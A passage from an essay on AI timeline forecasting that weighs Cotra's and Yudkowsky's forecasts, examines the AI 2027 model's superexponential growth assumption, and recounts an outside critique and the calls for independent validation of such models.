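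That is a good reason to distrust the judgement behind the anchors, but it doesn't explain the model's error, which came from the figure for algorithmic progress and had nothing to do with worms. Alexander is right that the median depends little on the extremes.

The two also disagree about test-time compute, the practice of having a model use more computation on each answer. Alexander considers it a real change, but too small to count as a new paradigm. *Contra Alexander* says it explains much of the recent progress and is exactly the kind of development Yudkowsky had in mind. As evidence, the post estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter objected that extra computation on each answer quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people. Yudkowsky never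 specified how large a change would count as a new paradigm, so neither side can settle the point by measurement.

Another commenter told a story about a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine, marks it with chalk, and charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter thought any bureaucracy could order a 169-page report, but reaching a correct conclusion takes tacit knowledge that equations and graphs don't supply. However, the engineer's client can check whether the machine works, while someone who reads two forecasts about 2040 can't yet tell which author has the tacit knowledge. Without the reasoning behind the forecasts, the reader can only defer to one author or the other.

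The same commenter suspected that a bureaucracy would choose a forecaster who sincerely arrived at an unsurprising date. This is hard to test, since such a forecaster wouldn't notice the pressure. People have also proposed the opposite bias, in which forecasters who want to live to see AGI choose dates that are too early.

A third reader described an alternative to publishing a weak number. In 2015 this reader had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the published report explained this and included a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each. A timeline modeller could do the same, but has less reason to leave out the number. At the toy example's growth rates, even Cotra's enormous uncertainty about the compute requirement gives a range of about 38 years, which a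 funder can still use.

*Contra Alexander* concludes that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's much better, which is premature because TAI hasn't arrived. Cotra did move her median from about 2050 to 2040 within two years, and her original model gave less than a 10 percent chance of TAI arriving as early as many people now expect. If it arrives around 2030, Yudkowsky will have been right that her dates were too late. But his forecast of "well before 2050" covers so many years that it could hardly fail as early as hers did. Cotra also published figures that people could check by 2025, and she came close on spending and the price of compute. Yudkowsky offered much less to check, so we can't yet tell from their records whose way of forecasting is better.

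### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published almost everything about its forecast when it released *AI 2027* in April 2025. The main text, which Alexander helped write, is a story about AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. The team also published five research appendices and the code for its simulations. The timelines appendix forecasts when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

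This model is only partly compute-based. It mainly extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80 percent success until that horizon reaches a threshold for superhuman coding. It uses compute only as one of two contributors to the pace of research. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland put the threshold at 10 years and his co-author put it at a month and a half.

They each gave about a 40 percent chance that the time horizon would grow exponentially, and about the same that it would grow "superexponentially", with every doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

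T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10 × T. The team's central value for T was 4.5 months, so on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

The starting value therefore matters very little. Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half of working time takes about ten doublings, or 29 months. Starting from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, delays the result by only about 15 months, whereas with ordinary exponential growth the delay would be more than 13 years. The threshold hardly matters either. Lifland's threshold was 80 times longer than his co-author's, but the curve reaches it less than eight months later.

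A Reddit user ran the team's code with AI's starting ability set to 15 nanoseconds of work. The most likely date for superhuman coding was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035 because the simulation also included slower kinds of growth. An AI system that can do only 15 nanoseconds of work is not close to replacing programmers, so the early dates depended mainly on the assumed shape of the growth curve and hardly at all on what AI could already do.

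### The outside critique and the corrections

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the timelines model. Some of the faults were visible in the team's write-up. It gave almost no equations, but the critic could derive the formula from its 10 percent rule and see that it led to infinity. The team could answer that the curve only has to be accurate over a short period, and that the model stops using it once the threshold is reached. The critic replied that such an unusual curve needs strong evidence, and that the reasons in the write-up were weak.

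One of those reasons was that companies now release models sooner after training them. The critic showed that this made recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That may be true for people, but AI systems learn from examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than long ones. The time horizon had also been doubling faster since 2024, but METR itself had warned that this might be a one-time gain.

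The critic also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both grew faster than exponentially and matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critic needed neither the team's code nor its write-up to do this. The result is probably the strongest objection to the model, because fitting the same data more carefully can't show which curve is right.

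The critic found another fault by working with the code. The simulation assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research and had already raised the pace by about 10 percent. When the critic ran the same formula backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022. But Lifland's co-author had estimated in the write-up that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

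The team's preferred method had a different problem. Its first step was to estimate when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In the write-up, the team fitted a curve to past scores and got an 80 percent range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the code didn't use that curve. It used a range entered by each forecaster. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and his co-author's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the curve had informed their choices.

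The critic at first accused the team of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. A careful reader could therefore have noticed that the dates didn't match, but would have needed the code to establish that the fitted curve played no direct part in the simulation.

The critic found a similar gap between the model and the best-known graph of its forecast. According to the caption, each doubling was 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. An early version of the graph also showed the latest AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15. Members of the project had cited new results near the graph's curve as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced the graph, which the team had meant only as a rough illustration. He then compared the graph with actual simulations and agreed it wasn't representative.

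Lifland also checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He accepted some of the objections and promised several changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about method. An update in early June had already allowed for uncertainty about the 10 percent rate, which the original model had treated as exact. The critic thought most of the objections still applied.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the old one in December 2025, gave later dates mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less. The old model's handling of this speedup had produced the implausible result when the critic ran it backwards, although this doesn't prove the critique prompted the change. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his own median earlier again. These revisions suggest that readers should treat any single release as provisional.

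The episode gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about authority. According to the project, hundreds of people had reviewed the text, but an outsider still found faults in the model after its release. If the team had published only a date, though, no outsider could have found those faults.

### How readers received AI 2027

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and a YouTube video about it later drew millions of views. Presumably very few of these people opened the simulation code. The critic suspected that the work spread because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. If so, the appendices may have persuaded many people who never read them, as Yudkowsky feared would happen with Cotra's report.

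The title also reduced the forecast to one year, 2027. The authors presented that year as plausible for the events in the story, but none of them had it as their median.

One commenter on *Contra Alexander* defended the team, saying its members had been as open as possible about the limits of their approach and patient with the many people who misread or oversimplified it. That is a fair defence of their conduct, but it also suggests that many readers miss even careful caveats. A forecaster who wants readers to remember a range could put it in the title.

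### The lack of independent validation

Climate models and economic projections go through much more testing than timeline models do. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks independent validation of influential models. They recommend that outsiders challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and systematically compare predictions with outcomes. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

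Nobody appears to have systematically and independently rebuilt Cotra's or Davidson's model. Hobbhahn, Alexander and John Crox all changed the inputs and kept most of the structure. Crox came closest to what Sarma and colleagues want, because he compared several inputs with what happened between 2020 and 2025. His result of 2030 shows how far Davidson's date moves with better data, but it doesn't test the assumption that a developer who can afford the required compute will be able to build TAI.

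An independent team could test a model's structure by giving it only the data available in, say, 2015 and checking its predictions for 2025. Cotra similarly applied her method to earlier years and found that it would still have pointed to around 2050. This is evidence against Platt's law, since her date didn't recede as time passed, but a method can give the same wrong answer every year. Yudkowsky also distrusted such exercises, because people who already know what happened can choose the trend that fits. Outsiders could reduce that risk by recording their predictions for the next few years.
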